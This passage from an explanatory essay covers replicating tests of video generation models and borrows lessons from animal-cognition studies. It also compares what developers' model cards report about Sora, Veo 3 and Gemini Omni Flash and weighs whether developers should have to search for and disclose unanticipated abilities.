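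Results that are only just significant are also hard to repeat. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, point out that if a study with a p-value of 0.049 estimated the effect exactly right, a repeat of the same size would be significant only about half the time. They also simulated 40,000 studies with varying power and treated the significant ones as published. About 60% of the published results would replicate, but only about half or fewer of those that were just barely significant would.

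In the maze example, if the true gap on the dead-end mazes is five points, repeating the comparison with 200 mazes each would produce a significant result only about 44% of the time. A failed repeat would therefore provide little evidence about whether the generator has any ability beyond the cue.

Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton conclude that many claims about animals are "practically unfalsifiable". A small replication rarely gives an estimate precise enough to contradict the original, and sometimes nobody can run one. For example, their laboratory at Cambridge published a series of experiments on how California scrub-jays protect their hidden food, but it no longer keeps the birds.

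Commercial video models can become unavailable in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, so outside researchers can no longer use it to repeat the maze tests on Sora 2. They can still rescore the clips if the original researchers published them. This is a good reason to release every clip, including the failures.

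Even in a small sample, many trials with one animal can provide strong evidence about that animal, and a group average can hide its ability. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues give the example of Megan, a chimpanzee who was correct in 80 of 100 trials while learning the trap-tube task. No other chimpanzee tested with her did significantly better than chance. Similarly, 200 mazes can be enough for a claim about one video model.

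More trials help even when there are few subjects. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton simulated experiments in which seven rooks looked slightly longer at impossible events than at possible ones. With one trial per condition and a true difference of 50 milliseconds, the estimate pointed in the wrong direction 32% of the time. With 100 trials per condition, the simulated experiments detected the difference very reliably.

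However, results from one laboratory can give a misleading picture of a species. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton describe a test in which an animal has to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food. Squirrel monkeys had a median score of 5% in Kyoto and 60% in St Andrews. If the two sites had tested different species, researchers would probably have reported a species difference. Scores for Sora 2 vary just as widely between sets of mazes, so it is risky to rank two video models using scores from separate studies.

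Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton define a replication by the claim it tests. A replication should draw new subjects, settings, treatments and measurements from the range that the claim covers. To replicate the claim that a generator can solve mazes, a second team should write its own prompt and its own code for making the mazes and scoring the solutions. Rerunning the original mazes would test only whether the generator can solve those mazes.

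### What developers publish about video models

Developers usually describe their tests in a *model card* or *system card*, a document they publish alongside a model. The table summarizes the cards for four video generators: OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026).

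| Model | Output quality | Content safety | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | No scores | Tests for nudity, election deception, self-harm and violence, with more than 15,000 clips from outside testers | No evidence of significant cyber, weapons or autonomy risks, but no test described |
| Veo 3 | Human preferences and how well clips follow prompts | Policy violations, bias and deepfakes | Little evidence of self-replication, tool use or cyber risks, and limited weapons-related capability |
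| Sora 2 | No scores | Scores for blocking six kinds of harmful content | Not covered |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Postponed until its release to developers | Human and automated attempts to break the safety rules | No results for this model |

None of the four cards reports a search for unexpected abilities. Outside testers of Sora looked for new risks but concentrated on harmful content and ways around the safeguards. Even advertised abilities may go unmeasured. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both promoted the realistic physics of Sora 2 and Veo 3, but neither model's card gives a physics score.

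Google DeepMind has since updated its cards for Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash, so the table describes only the original cards. Its other video cards are similar. The *Veo 2 Model Card* rates the risks from self-replication, tool use, cybersecurity and weapons as low. The *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* compares the model with Veo 3.1 Fast at making video from text and images.

World models have even less documentation. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed no card for any version of Genie, although Genie 4 was available to some subscribers. The company's description of its Genie 4 safety tests covers harmful content.

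A company may have searched for unanticipated abilities even if its model card doesn't mention a search. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this kind of search on Veo 3, but they published it as a research paper after the model's release, so someone who read only the original card would not have learned that Veo 3 could solve mazes.

Safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they handle severe risks, do not clearly fill the gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for advanced capabilities in the areas the framework tracks. An earlier version, which OpenAI applied to Sora, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI set aside the last three because they depend on interacting with computers, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which it considered beyond the scope of a video tool. That judgment was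 reasonable as a prediction of how people would use Sora, but weaker as a claim about what the network could do.

### Should developers have to search?

Developers are in the best position to search for unexpected abilities. They can turn off the prompt rewriter, check the training data and test a model before anyone builds it into a robot. The work required is a weak reason to skip a first sweep, since the Veo 3 sweep took only about 5% as many clips as outside testers made for Sora, though retests and hand scoring would add to the work.

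The main argument against requiring such a search is that it has no clear stopping point. A developer could try a few easy tasks, find nothing and present this as reassurance, even though a few failed clips cannot rule out an ability. Regulators also have no agreed set of tasks to require. Jena and colleagues counted only 34 benchmarks that evaluate world models, nearly all from the past three years. A fixed list would lose value once developers started training on it.

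Most of the abilities found so far are harmless, and studying symmetry puzzles takes time away from work on deepfakes, which are already a problem. Researchers therefore have good reason to begin with abilities that could matter in robots or surveillance, such as planning movement or tracking people who are out of view.

Developers could instead rely on users to discover abilities after release, because millions of people will try things that no test team would think of. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes continuous monitoring that uses feedback, logs and outside reports to find misuse and new patterns of use. But monitoring comes too late for a model whose weights are already public, and logs may not show that an unusual clip depended on a new ability.

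Requiring developers to disclose their searches for unanticipated reasoning abilities would be easier to defend than requiring them to pass one. Developers would list the tasks they tried, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the failures, or state that they had not searched. They could still search superficially, but outsiders could see how superficial the search was and test what the developer had left out.
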